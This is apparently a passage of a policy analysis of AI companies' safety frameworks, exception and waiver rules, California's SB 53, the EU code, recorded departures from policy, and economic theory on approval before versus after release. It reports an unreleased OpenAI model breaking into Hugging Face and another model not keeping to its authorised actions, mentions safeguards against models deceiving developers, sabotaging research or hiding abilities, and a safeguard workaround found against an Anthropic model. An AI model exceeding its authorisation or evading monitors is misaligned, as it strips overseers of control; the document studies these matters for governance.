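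This is the closest thing to an exception clause in these policies. It relaxes a stated rule for a stated kind of case, and someone has to approve it beforehand. It also gives reviewers a sensible question to answer, because they can't treat the lack of test results as evidence that the model is harmless. But the company sets no maximum number of testers and no end date for the trial, and it doesn't promise to disclose using the footnote. A trial with forty customers could gradually grow to four thousand, and it isn't clear when the full assessment would be due.

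Meta has a similar category, "controlled deployments", in which it gives a model to a limited percentage of a product's users before general release, for instance to compare two versions. If the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than those Meta has already deployed, Meta runs a preliminary assessment first. If it finds materially higher risk than expected, it must add enough protection before going ahead. Meta publishes the full preparedness report with the later general release, covering its tests, protections and reasoning, as well as what happened in the controlled deployment.

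Meta does a lighter check beforehand and publishes a fuller account afterwards. Whether the lighter check is enough depends partly on how many people are in the trial, which can be a large number even when the percentage is small. One per cent of a billion users is ten million people, which is hard to compare with Google DeepMind's "small number of trusted testers". Meta promises to publish the full report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", but sets no exact date, even for a general release.

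Updates raise a different problem, because whoever classifies an update as minor can spare it a full review without anyone having to request an exception. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, but a later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for accepting its risks. Meta presumes that a model with non-material modifications belongs in the same risk category as before, and Amazon repeats its tests before "major updates". These policies are reasonable ways to avoid testing every small correction from scratch, but a peer-reviewed analysis of the kind NASA requires would be useful for deciding which updates are minor. Google DeepMind already runs lighter tests to decide whether a version has changed enough to need a full assessment.

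Google DeepMind's rules for internal use depend on the danger. It doesn't require special deployment protections against misuse by its own staff, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions already deal with that risk. But if a model reaches one of the levels for automating AI research, or can get around basic oversight, the governance function must approve "high-risk internal deployments" in advance. These include using the model to build internal security infrastructure or to automate research. In the June example, engineers could have used such a model since April to tidy up documents, but would have needed approval before using it for research on its successor.

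This distinction makes sense because internal work of the second kind is the hardest to undo. But someone must still decide when ordinary coding help has become automated research, which may happen gradually. Amazon's promise not to release a model without safeguards is about public deployment, so it does little to restrict how its own engineers use the model before release. Meta regularly assesses the risk of catastrophe from its internal use and gives authorities a summary "as appropriate".

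### Conditions that already contain the flexibility

A developer also needs fewer exceptions if it writes its conditions loosely. Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each kind of dangerous model, to prevent theft of the weights. But it can accept a lower level if its security matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. In the second case, the company could publish a dangerous model's weights, which is irreversible, without needing an exception to its policy, as long as it first found the deployment risk acceptable.

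Meta's condition for its most dangerous category is looser still. It promises to guard the weights against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under this wording, Meta could leave out a protection it considered too expensive and still comply. NASA's slides rule out cost as an excuse.

Microsoft's policy has a different gap. It has not yet set thresholds for two dangers it tracks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation of people. Until it does, no rating for either danger can trigger the further review that a high-risk biological capability would. Microsoft could still pause over such a risk under its general promise, but if it didn't, outsiders would struggle to show that it should have.

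These companies also say little about what happens after they depart from their policies. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that its adherence has been "materially undermined". The review covers whether the company followed its own rules, and the results go to internal governance bodies, but the company doesn't promise to publish them. Meta is developing a procedure for staff to report non-compliance, anonymously if they wish. Every report will reach an internal oversight team and the two officials who can approve deployments, so a complaint that a release broke the rules would go to the people who approved it.

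### How the policies scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI tried to measure how much twelve of these policies commit their developers to do. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers scored every company on every criterion, and gave a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

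Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices would earn 75%. A company could therefore copy most of the better rules about who decides from its competitors, whereas better tests might depend on new science.

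Under a policy that met the study's standard on halting, the company would set a measurable sign of danger in advance and pair it with a measurable standard of protection. If a model showed the sign and the company could not meet the standard, the company would have to pause development or deployment until it could. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies instead use vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

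METR's count of halting conditions shows how many companies address when to stop, but not how hard it would be for a company to avoid stopping. A company whose policy is only that it "may consider" a pause can carry on without departing from that policy.

The study also assessed whether developers had people who could resist pressure to release models. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audit. An exception process needs someone who can refuse a request, and most of these policies did not describe such a person.

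Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company that behaves carefully but writes little would score badly. They acknowledge that their scoring is partly subjective and that low marks may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. Several of the policies have also changed. Anthropic's top score came before it cut back its binding rules in February 2026, and Meta has since given named roles to two officials, which might earn it more points for governance. The finding about discretionary language is less dated, since the 2026 texts still rely heavily on the word "appropriate".

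### California's duty to follow the policy

California's SB 53 turned these voluntary promises into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues warn that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a complaint against OpenAI has already raised that question.

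Under the law, no state official can excuse a company in advance, and the attorney general can only decide afterwards whether to sue. But the company writes its own framework and can include an exception procedure in it. Suppose the company in the example is a large frontier developer and publishes its one-rule policy as its framework. If it releases the model on 1 June without an approved report, it has broken the framework and probably the law. The same release would have complied if the framework had also allowed the committee to approve exceptions in writing and the committee had approved one for this release on 28 May.

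This gives developers a good reason to write proper exception clauses, but an equally good reason to write vague rules, which are harder to break. A clause allowing the committee to approve exceptions for stated reasons would at least leave a record that the attorney general could read. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards would give a court much less basis for deciding whether the developer had broken it.

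A company can also change the rule. SB 53 lets it make a material change to its framework first, then publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If the board in the example rewrote the rule on 28 May, the company could release the model on 1 June and the public might not see the new rule until 27 June. Anthropic's policy is stricter and requires the company to publish an amendment by the day it takes effect. Microsoft promises to publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, which matches the California deadline.

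The required justification still has some value, because a company that weakened a rule four days before a launch would have to give a reason in public, and readers could compare the dates. But the law doesn't require the reason to be good, and the model may have been in use for weeks before anyone reads it.

Some of the other duties make it risky for a developer to depart from its framework without saying so. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a large developer's report covers matters such as which outside evaluators took part and what else the company did to comply with its framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. The company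 in the example would therefore find it hard to describe its tests of the biology filter on 1 June without revealing that it had not finished them.

The statute's definition of "deploy" affects whether the company needs a transparency report before starting the trial with forty customers. Under the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The company could therefore start the trial without a report if the customers were there to find faults, but probably not if they were paying to use the model in their businesses. Either way, the company would have to follow its own framework, which might cover trials that the statute leaves out.

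This definition also excludes internal use, but the law still covers it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and send to the office in writing. The state therefore receives information about internal models that the public may never see. However, the summaries cover risks, so a developer could report an acceptable level of risk without mentioning that it had skipped a step in its framework to reach that conclusion.

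The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for these companies. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Delaying a launch by three weeks could easily cost more. Damage to the company's reputation, or penalties for several violations at once, might matter more to it than a single fine.

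### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which comes into force in January 2027, will add similar duties. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, setting a legal minimum that no company policy could lower. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law, though New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In California, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a similar ban, and SB 53 followed a year later without it.

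Without such a minimum, state law mostly enforces whatever the developer chose to promise. This suits a young field in which nobody is sure what the right safeguards are, and lawmakers don't have to rewrite a statute whenever the tests improve. But it makes the company's own rules on exceptions more important, since the law sets no stricter ones.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to setting a real condition for release. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks (large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons) are acceptable. The signatory makes this judgement itself, but by the time it puts the model on the market, it must give the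 EU's AI Office a model report explaining the judgement.

The code expressly allows a signatory to deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for going ahead and describe any material changes to the risks. This at least shows that regulators can give companies in a hurry a short, limited extension and still receive the most important reasoning at the start.

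Fifteen business days is three weeks if no holidays intervene, the same as the delay in the example. A company that released its model on 1 June would owe the full report on 22 June, the day its committee expected to finish. The provision lets the company finish writing the report after the release, but the company must still decide beforehand whether the risks are acceptable. It has to wait for the missing tests of the biology filter if they are essential to that decision, but can release the model first if they would only add detail to a conclusion it can already defend.

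Developers could borrow this distinction between late paperwork and missing evidence for their own policies. A rule that treats them alike will be either too strict about late paperwork or too lenient about missing evidence. The two can be hard to separate, because a team that wants to launch will tend to describe its missing evidence as paperwork, so someone outside the team should decide which it is.

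### Waivers in the US government

The US government has gone further than any of these companies by writing explicit waivers into its rules for some of its own AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output can significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing a system before use, assessing its likely impact, monitoring it and ensuring that people can oversee it.

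An agency's chief AI officer, in coordination with other relevant officials, can waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing, based on an assessment of that system and its setting, that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must track waivers, report them to the budget office and reassess them if the system's circumstances change significantly. The officer can revoke a waiver at any time.

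This is an exception as defined at the start. The first ground covers cases where following a safety rule can be the more dangerous choice, which company policies tend to ignore. For instance, if a failing fraud detector is wrongly stopping people's benefits, an agency might need to replace it before finishing every test of the new one. The second ground is much broader, and agencies under pressure will naturally see their own operations as critical. The memorandum also makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, so the person who decides whether to relax a rule has a reason to want the system in use, as OpenAI's CEO does.

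The January 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that senior review in cases of urgent military need. No waiver can remove the legal review, so lawyers must still examine whether the weapon is lawful.

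The waiver is a form of prior approval, because the deputy secretary must grant it before the department can skip the senior review. Unlike an emergency authorisation, the waiver doesn't lapse after a set period under the directive, and officials don't have to hold the missed review later. A weapon fielded in a crisis could therefore stay in service after the crisis without ever having the full review. Congress has partly addressed this by requiring the department to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and on those that received waivers. Members of Congress can at least ask why a weapon that skipped its review is still in use.

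## Recorded departures from AI safety policies

The published rules give little idea of what happens when a launch date is close and a safety step is unfinished. The few recorded cases come from journalists, court testimony, a watchdog group's complaint and the companies' own notes. In several, the people involved still disagree about whether anyone broke a rule.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviews new models. According to Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs a review before its first release or its deployment in another product. They set up the board's processes in 2021 and later used them for GPT-4, among other models.

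In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. The fullest account is an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than a hundred interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises their findings.

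OpenAI's leaders reportedly did not know about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps more junior staff gave the advice and nobody told their superiors that Microsoft had ignored it. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which the CEO, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

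The public had seen signs of Microsoft's tests in India much earlier. After Bing's new chatbot told a New York Times columnist in February 2023 that its name was Sydney and that it loved him, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered it months before. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That could be true of the first tests without ruling out a later one with GPT-4. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but according to Madhyamam the company later confirmed that they had.

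The board could have reviewed GPT-4 before its public launch even if an earlier test skipped the board, so both companies could truthfully say that the board reviewed the model. How the thresholds applied to a small trial in 2022 is also unclear, because Microsoft described them later. But if the reported account is right, the test departed from a rule of prior review, and nobody had approved an exception. Microsoft already had the model, so it could start the test without waiting for anyone at OpenAI. The board could have stopped a hosted test at any time, but only if someone had told it the test was running.

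### Claims that a model had clearance

The New Yorker's reporters also describe GPT-4 features that supposedly had safety approval but did not. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar problem when she testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (2026), Murati said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

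In the Indian case, Microsoft reportedly ignored the board. Murati's account describes a false claim of permission to skip the board, which is harder to catch. Colleagues who think a release needs approval may ask to see it, but they have less reason to ask once they hear that the lawyers have dealt with the matter. A signed record of the decision would have let Murati check the claim immediately. It would also have shown whether the legal team had the authority to excuse a model from a safety review, which is separate from whether the release was lawful. Under NASA's rule that whoever sets a requirement must agree to any waiver, the request would have gone back to the safety board.

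Courthouse News reported that former board members and a former employee said they had raised broader concerns about OpenAI's safety processes as the company restructured. Fortune (2026) lists McCauley and Helen Toner, another former board member, among the witnesses the jury heard.

Much of this evidence comes from people with reasons to criticize Altman. Musk runs a competing AI company, and his lawyers used testimony from Murati, Toner and others to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The New Yorker also relied on memos by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both later left to found their own AI companies, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, which concerns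 Musk's motives more than Murati's claim.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). But Musk had sued over OpenAI's shift away from its original non-profit form, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled Murati about the safety board.

### Anthropic's late tests

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required it to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. One round of tests finished three days late. The company has not named anyone who approved the delay in advance. It disclosed the delay on 15 October 2024, when it published version 2.0 of the policy, which extended the interval to six months.

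Anthropic reported the deviation alongside a policy amendment that lengthened the interval between tests. It said that the old definition of the interval was ambiguous and that a tight deadline could lead to rushed tests that underestimated a model. The second reason is a good one, because a test that misses a dangerous ability can be worse than a late test. But the amendment was a much bigger change than the three-day delay, which added about 3% to one interval. Version 2.0 doubled all future intervals, so a model could gain abilities for twice as long before the next scheduled tests.

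Anthropic listed three other shortfalls in the same note, and at least one looks more serious than the late finish. Some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Without them, a model may look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic had recorded the omission in an internal report and thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

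In one domain, Anthropic had also not designed its tests to establish a safety margin mentioned in the old policy. The margin was meant to give warning before further scaling made a model dangerous, but Anthropic said its methods could not yet predict it with confidence. The company relied on rough forecasts instead and rewrote the policy to say so. An exception would have suited this case well, because the policy required something nobody at the company knew how to do. Someone could have approved the rough forecasts for one round of tests and recorded the reasons, while the researchers worked on a better method.

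The last shortfall involved ambiguous wording in the policy. Anthropic had replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of how well a model works on its own. It thought the new tasks were better, but acknowledged that one could read the old policy as also requiring a policy update. It promised to clarify such ambiguities proactively.

Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. That seems plausible for the three-day delay, but the company was judging its own conduct, and readers had to trust its account of the tests. It did at least publish the list, even though a company that kept no such list would look more compliant. It also said it needed a better process for tracking whether it followed its policy.

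### An amendment eight days before a launch

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy still tied specific safeguards to specific capabilities. Models that reached certain thresholds needed stronger protections called ASL-3, which included a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model. A footnote excluded some attackers from that standard. Until 14 May, the only insiders it excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning staff who worked for a very capable foreign government, willingly or under pressure.

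On that day, Anthropic changed the footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It called this a minor revision and published it with a list of changes. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released with ASL-3 protections.

The launch complied with the policy as it stood that day, so nobody had to approve an exception. Without the amendment, the launch would have been a departure unless Anthropic's security already met the older standard. Outsiders can read both versions of the footnote, but they can't check whether the security met that standard because they can't test Anthropic's defences against a skilled employee.

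In October 2024, Anthropic had published plans for protection against insiders, which it described as non-binding. It intended to run an insider-threat programme, divide staff into clearance levels and require more than one person to authorise access to the model's weights. The amendment still allowed these measures, but under its new footnote Anthropic could meet its own standard even if they weren't good enough to stop a sophisticated insider. Critics had reason to doubt that this change was minor, since employees are among the people best placed to steal a model.

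Critics also objected to the timing. If a company lowers a requirement just before it applies, the requirement never constrains the company. A defender could reply that developers write these policies before they understand the risks, and learn most about a model shortly before its release. An honest company might then find a rule stricter than necessary. Since the policy is voluntary and expresses the company's own judgement, it would be odd for the company to keep following a rule it now thinks is mistaken.

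The reply shows that a late amendment can be honest, but outsiders have no good way to tell it from one made for convenience. A late change also leaves them no time to object before the model is released. Anthropic could have reduced both problems by announcing the change a few weeks earlier and inviting comments. Or, if the new evidence was only about Claude Opus 4, it could have approved an exception for that model and left the footnote unchanged. Anthropic would then have had to hold the next model to the old standard or justify another exception.

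### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing the model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Anyone could see that the card was missing, so the delay was far easier to notice than Microsoft's test in India. But the public couldn't tell from this who had approved the release or what they knew.

A model card can be late without any departure from a safety policy. The main rules in Google DeepMind's framework are about testing models and approving deployments. The company could have done both on time and been slow to write up the results, or it could have released the model with some tests unfinished, in which case the people who approved the release lacked evidence. Readers can tell from a later card which of these happened only if it gives the dates of the tests.

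California now requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which makes a gap between release and reporting riskier. A developer could still argue that it released an early version mainly for evaluation.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the release of such a model, and the company had some safeguards against misuse by people. Fortune (2026) reported that these included automated monitoring and a programme that gives trusted users access to the model's advanced capabilities.

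The dispute is about a different set of safeguards, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework also required these once the model counted as High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had apparently released it without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaint five days after the launch.

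OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only if High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had wanted to clarify the intent.

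OpenAI's reading makes some sense as a safety rule, because a model that can break into computers but soon loses track of what it is doing is less able to carry out a harmful plan of its own. However, that reading may still differ from the rule the company had published. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and said they did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous rather than admitting that it had not followed its plan or updated it beforehand.

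OpenAI and the Midas Project agree that OpenAI reviewed the model before the release, but they disagree about whether it applied the right rule. There was a departure only if the Midas Project is right. In that case, the advisory group's review did not turn the departure into an exception, because the group had judged that the model lacked long-range autonomy and had not decided that it could go without safeguards the policy required.

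Whether the model had long-range autonomy is also disputed. OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on tests of related abilities. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new model lacked long-range autonomy.

In the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High as a precaution. It was less cautious about autonomy, where it did not apply the extra safeguards because the model had not shown the ability in proxy tests. In the same month, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence. It therefore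 took the more cautious course and published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its more capable future models even if they did not cross the threshold.

OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by changing the sentence before the launch, which both California's law and its own framework allow. The Midas Project similarly said that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before releasing the model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed.

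California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders found the problem without a leak or a lawsuit because OpenAI had published both the framework and a fairly detailed safety report. If OpenAI had disclosed less about the model, the Midas Project would have had a weaker case.

The same critics raised a related complaint in July 2026, after one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to meet the framework's criteria for Critical capability in cybersecurity. Johnston agreed and pointed out that the model had operated independently. The incident involved a later model, so it can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. But OpenAI had underestimated what the later model could do, and the main risk of relying on proxies is underestimating a model in this way.

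### Pauses and a withdrawal in 2026

OpenAI responded to that break-in by stopping work first and reviewing afterwards. Constantin reported that it paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment and put its largest frontier training run on hold. It had also paused work on Astra because of the model's possible Critical capability. Because the work had stopped, a slow review delayed OpenAI's plans but did not leave a risky process running.

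Constantin also describes OpenAI's new monitoring system, which checks every token (a short piece of text) that a model processes and aims to raise an alert within thirty minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI has applied it to all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August. This oversight happens after the model has acted, but soon enough to interrupt many long tasks, rather than months later. A model that can break into computers could still do harm in less than thirty minutes.

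In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Because OpenAI made the decision before the release, it didn't have to withdraw the model from customers who had come to depend on it.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a publicly available version of Anthropic's more capable Mythos system. The Trump administration then restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the restriction extended to foreign-born employees working in the United States, and that Anthropic responded by shutting the model down entirely. The shutdown lasted 18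 days.

This was a government restriction. Anthropic had not asked for an exception to its own policy, and no company committee had reviewed and refused one. The case still shows that a developer can withdraw a widely used hosted model, and it gives an idea of how a late refusal affects users, since everyone lost access, including those who had never tried to misuse the model.

Before Anthropic brought the model back, it added a new layer of safeguards and tried to persuade federal agencies that the model was safe to use again. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards before the second release, and they had a known weakness to test, the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic said that this technique now failed about 99% of the time, and that the remaining answers used public information or gave an attacker no meaningful help.

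The government did not demand perfect safeguards, and Anthropic has said that it is "probably impossible" to make any model immune to such workarounds. If that is true, weaknesses will keep turning up after release, even after careful review. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way to evaluate them and decide how to respond. A new executive order also asks companies to give the government access to their models thirty days before public release, which might catch some weaknesses while they are still easy to fix.

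### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Nobody can tell from these cases how often AI companies depart from their policies, because a company can approve an exception privately and never disclose it. The known cases could be most of the departures or a tiny share of them. NASA kept records of its space shuttle waivers, so investigators could count them, but AI developers publish no comparable list.

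The known departures from policy are not a fair sample. A public release without a model card is easy to notice, while a missed step in internal use may never become public. Much of the evidence about OpenAI's safety board came out because former colleagues fell out and Musk went to court. Anthropic's late tests are on record because Anthropic reported them. Ranking companies by known departures would therefore penalise those that publish detailed rules and admit mistakes, and favour those with vague policies.

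Refusals are missing from the record too. If a safety committee turns down a request for an early release and the team waits three weeks, the public sees an ordinary launch. The record therefore looks the same whether prior approval has prevented many bad releases or committees have agreed to nearly every request.

The recorded cases are not enough to determine whether approving exceptions before or after the fact is safer. Comparing the two would require similar releases under each approach and a way to measure the harm that followed, but the known cases differ in the company, the model and the rule at stake. Serious harm from AI models is also rare and hard to trace, so the lack of a known disaster after a release is only weak evidence that the decision was a good one.

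## Economic and legal theory of control before and after an act

For decades, economists have compared control before an act with control after it, mostly for accidents, medicines and company mergers. Lawyers have older rules for cases in which someone acts without permission and the person in charge approves the act later. Few of these writers were thinking about AI companies, but their arguments help explain when each timing works better, which the recorded cases can't.

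### Safety standards and liability for harm

A government can make people careful by setting safety standards for them to meet before they start a risky activity, or by making them pay afterwards for any harm they cause. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which works better: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

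The first factor often favours liability, because the people who run an activity tend to know it best. Liability can also be cheaper, since courts deal only with actual accidents, while a regulator has to check everyone. The other two factors favour safety standards, for reasons set out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983). The best level of care for society minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident times the damage it would do. A company that faces only liability leaves out part of that harm, because it counts only what it expects to pay. That is the probability of an accident, times the chance that someone sues, times the damage or the company's total assets, whichever is smaller.

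For example, suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, the company has $2 billion, and victims could trace the damage to it only half the time. The company then expects to pay $1 billion per accident, so it takes the precautions that would suit a harm one-tenth as large.

In Shavell's model, the regulator can't see each company's circumstances, so it sets one safety standard to suit the average risk. As a result, companies with safer activities spend too much on precautions and those with more dangerous ones spend too little. Standards still do better than liability when companies are similar or when small assets or unlikely lawsuits badly weaken liability.

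Combining a minimum standard with liability is often best. Every company meets the standard, and the more dangerous ones take extra care because they would still have to pay for harm. The regulator can therefore set the standard lower than it would without liability. But if lawsuits are very unlikely or the companies have very few assets, liability adds nothing.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion about negligence, under which a company pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. Companies that can't predict how much care a court will expect may take the wrong amount. A safety standard can correct this, and again it should be lower than a standard used alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on that paper, treat its argument as a conjecture and complete it with what they call a mild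 premise.

An AI company makes a similar choice when it decides how to control its own managers. In the June example, the product team knows the model best, which is a reason to let it decide and hold it responsible later. But a manager who releases the model early could never pay for the damage from a biological attack, and investigators might not be able to trace the attack to the model. The company's harshest penalty would probably be dismissal. Shavell's reasoning therefore supports prior approval for departures from policy that could lead to a catastrophe. Later accountability could be enough for a model card that is three days late, because outsiders would notice and the damage would be small.

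The company can also combine approval beforehand with accountability afterward. If managers know they will have to answer for the results, the committee can check the request more quickly than if its approval were the only safeguard.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the choice between preserving and developing land to explain why irreversibility matters. Owners who preserve the land this year can still develop it next year, when they may know more about what it is worth, but they lose that choice if they develop it now. Developing the land now should therefore offer enough extra benefit to make up for the lost choice, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

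In an invented example, a company can publish a model's weights now or wait three weeks for its tests. Publishing now is worth 30 units if the model is safe and does 100 units of harm if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is 20%, so publishing now is worth 4 units on average (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100) and would pass a simple test of benefits against harms. Waiting reduces the benefit to 27 units but lets the company learn for certain whether the model is safe. The company then publishes only a safe model, so waiting is worth 21.6 units on average (0.8 × 27), much more than publishing now.

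This argument assumes that the company learns something while it waits. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study the opposite case, in which nobody can learn an activity's effects until it starts. A regulator can block the activity before it starts, or let it begin and order the company to undo it later at a cost. They find the regulator should block it beforehand only if it is harmful on average and the cost of undoing it is above a certain level.

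Suppose a product will be used for four months and is equally likely to do 10 units of good every month or 12 units of harm every month. The regulator learns which after the first month. The product is harmful on average, but if withdrawing it would do 10 units of harm, the regulator should still let it start. A good product does 40 units of good, and a bad one does 22 units of harm (12 in the first month and 10 from the withdrawal), so the average result is a gain of 9. If withdrawal would do 30 units of harm, the average result is a loss of 1 and the regulator should block the product. If withdrawal would do more than 36 units of harm, the regulator wouldn't withdraw even a product it knew to be harmful, because leaving it in use for the remaining three months would do less harm.

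Both arguments apply to the release on 1 June. If the committee waits, it can learn the results of the filter tests, but not how customers will use the model. When a team asks for an exception because evidence is missing, the committee should therefore ask whether a delay would produce it. If only real use can produce it, a small hosted release may be more informative than another month of discussion, provided the company can easily withdraw the model.

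### Evidence that keeps arriving

A real committee learns gradually. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models this with a product whose value becomes clearer first through costly tests and then through use. An ideal decision-maker keeps updating the probability that the product is good. Before release, it abandons the product if that probability falls below one threshold and releases it if the probability rises above a second, higher one. After release, it withdraws the product if bad news lowers the probability below a third.

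In the model, an unregulated company would release the product immediately and never withdraw it, because it earns the same profit whether the product is good or bad for society. Henry and colleagues compare three ways to change this: making the company pay while a harmful product is on sale, giving a regulator the power to withdraw the product, and both requiring approval before release and allowing withdrawal afterwards.

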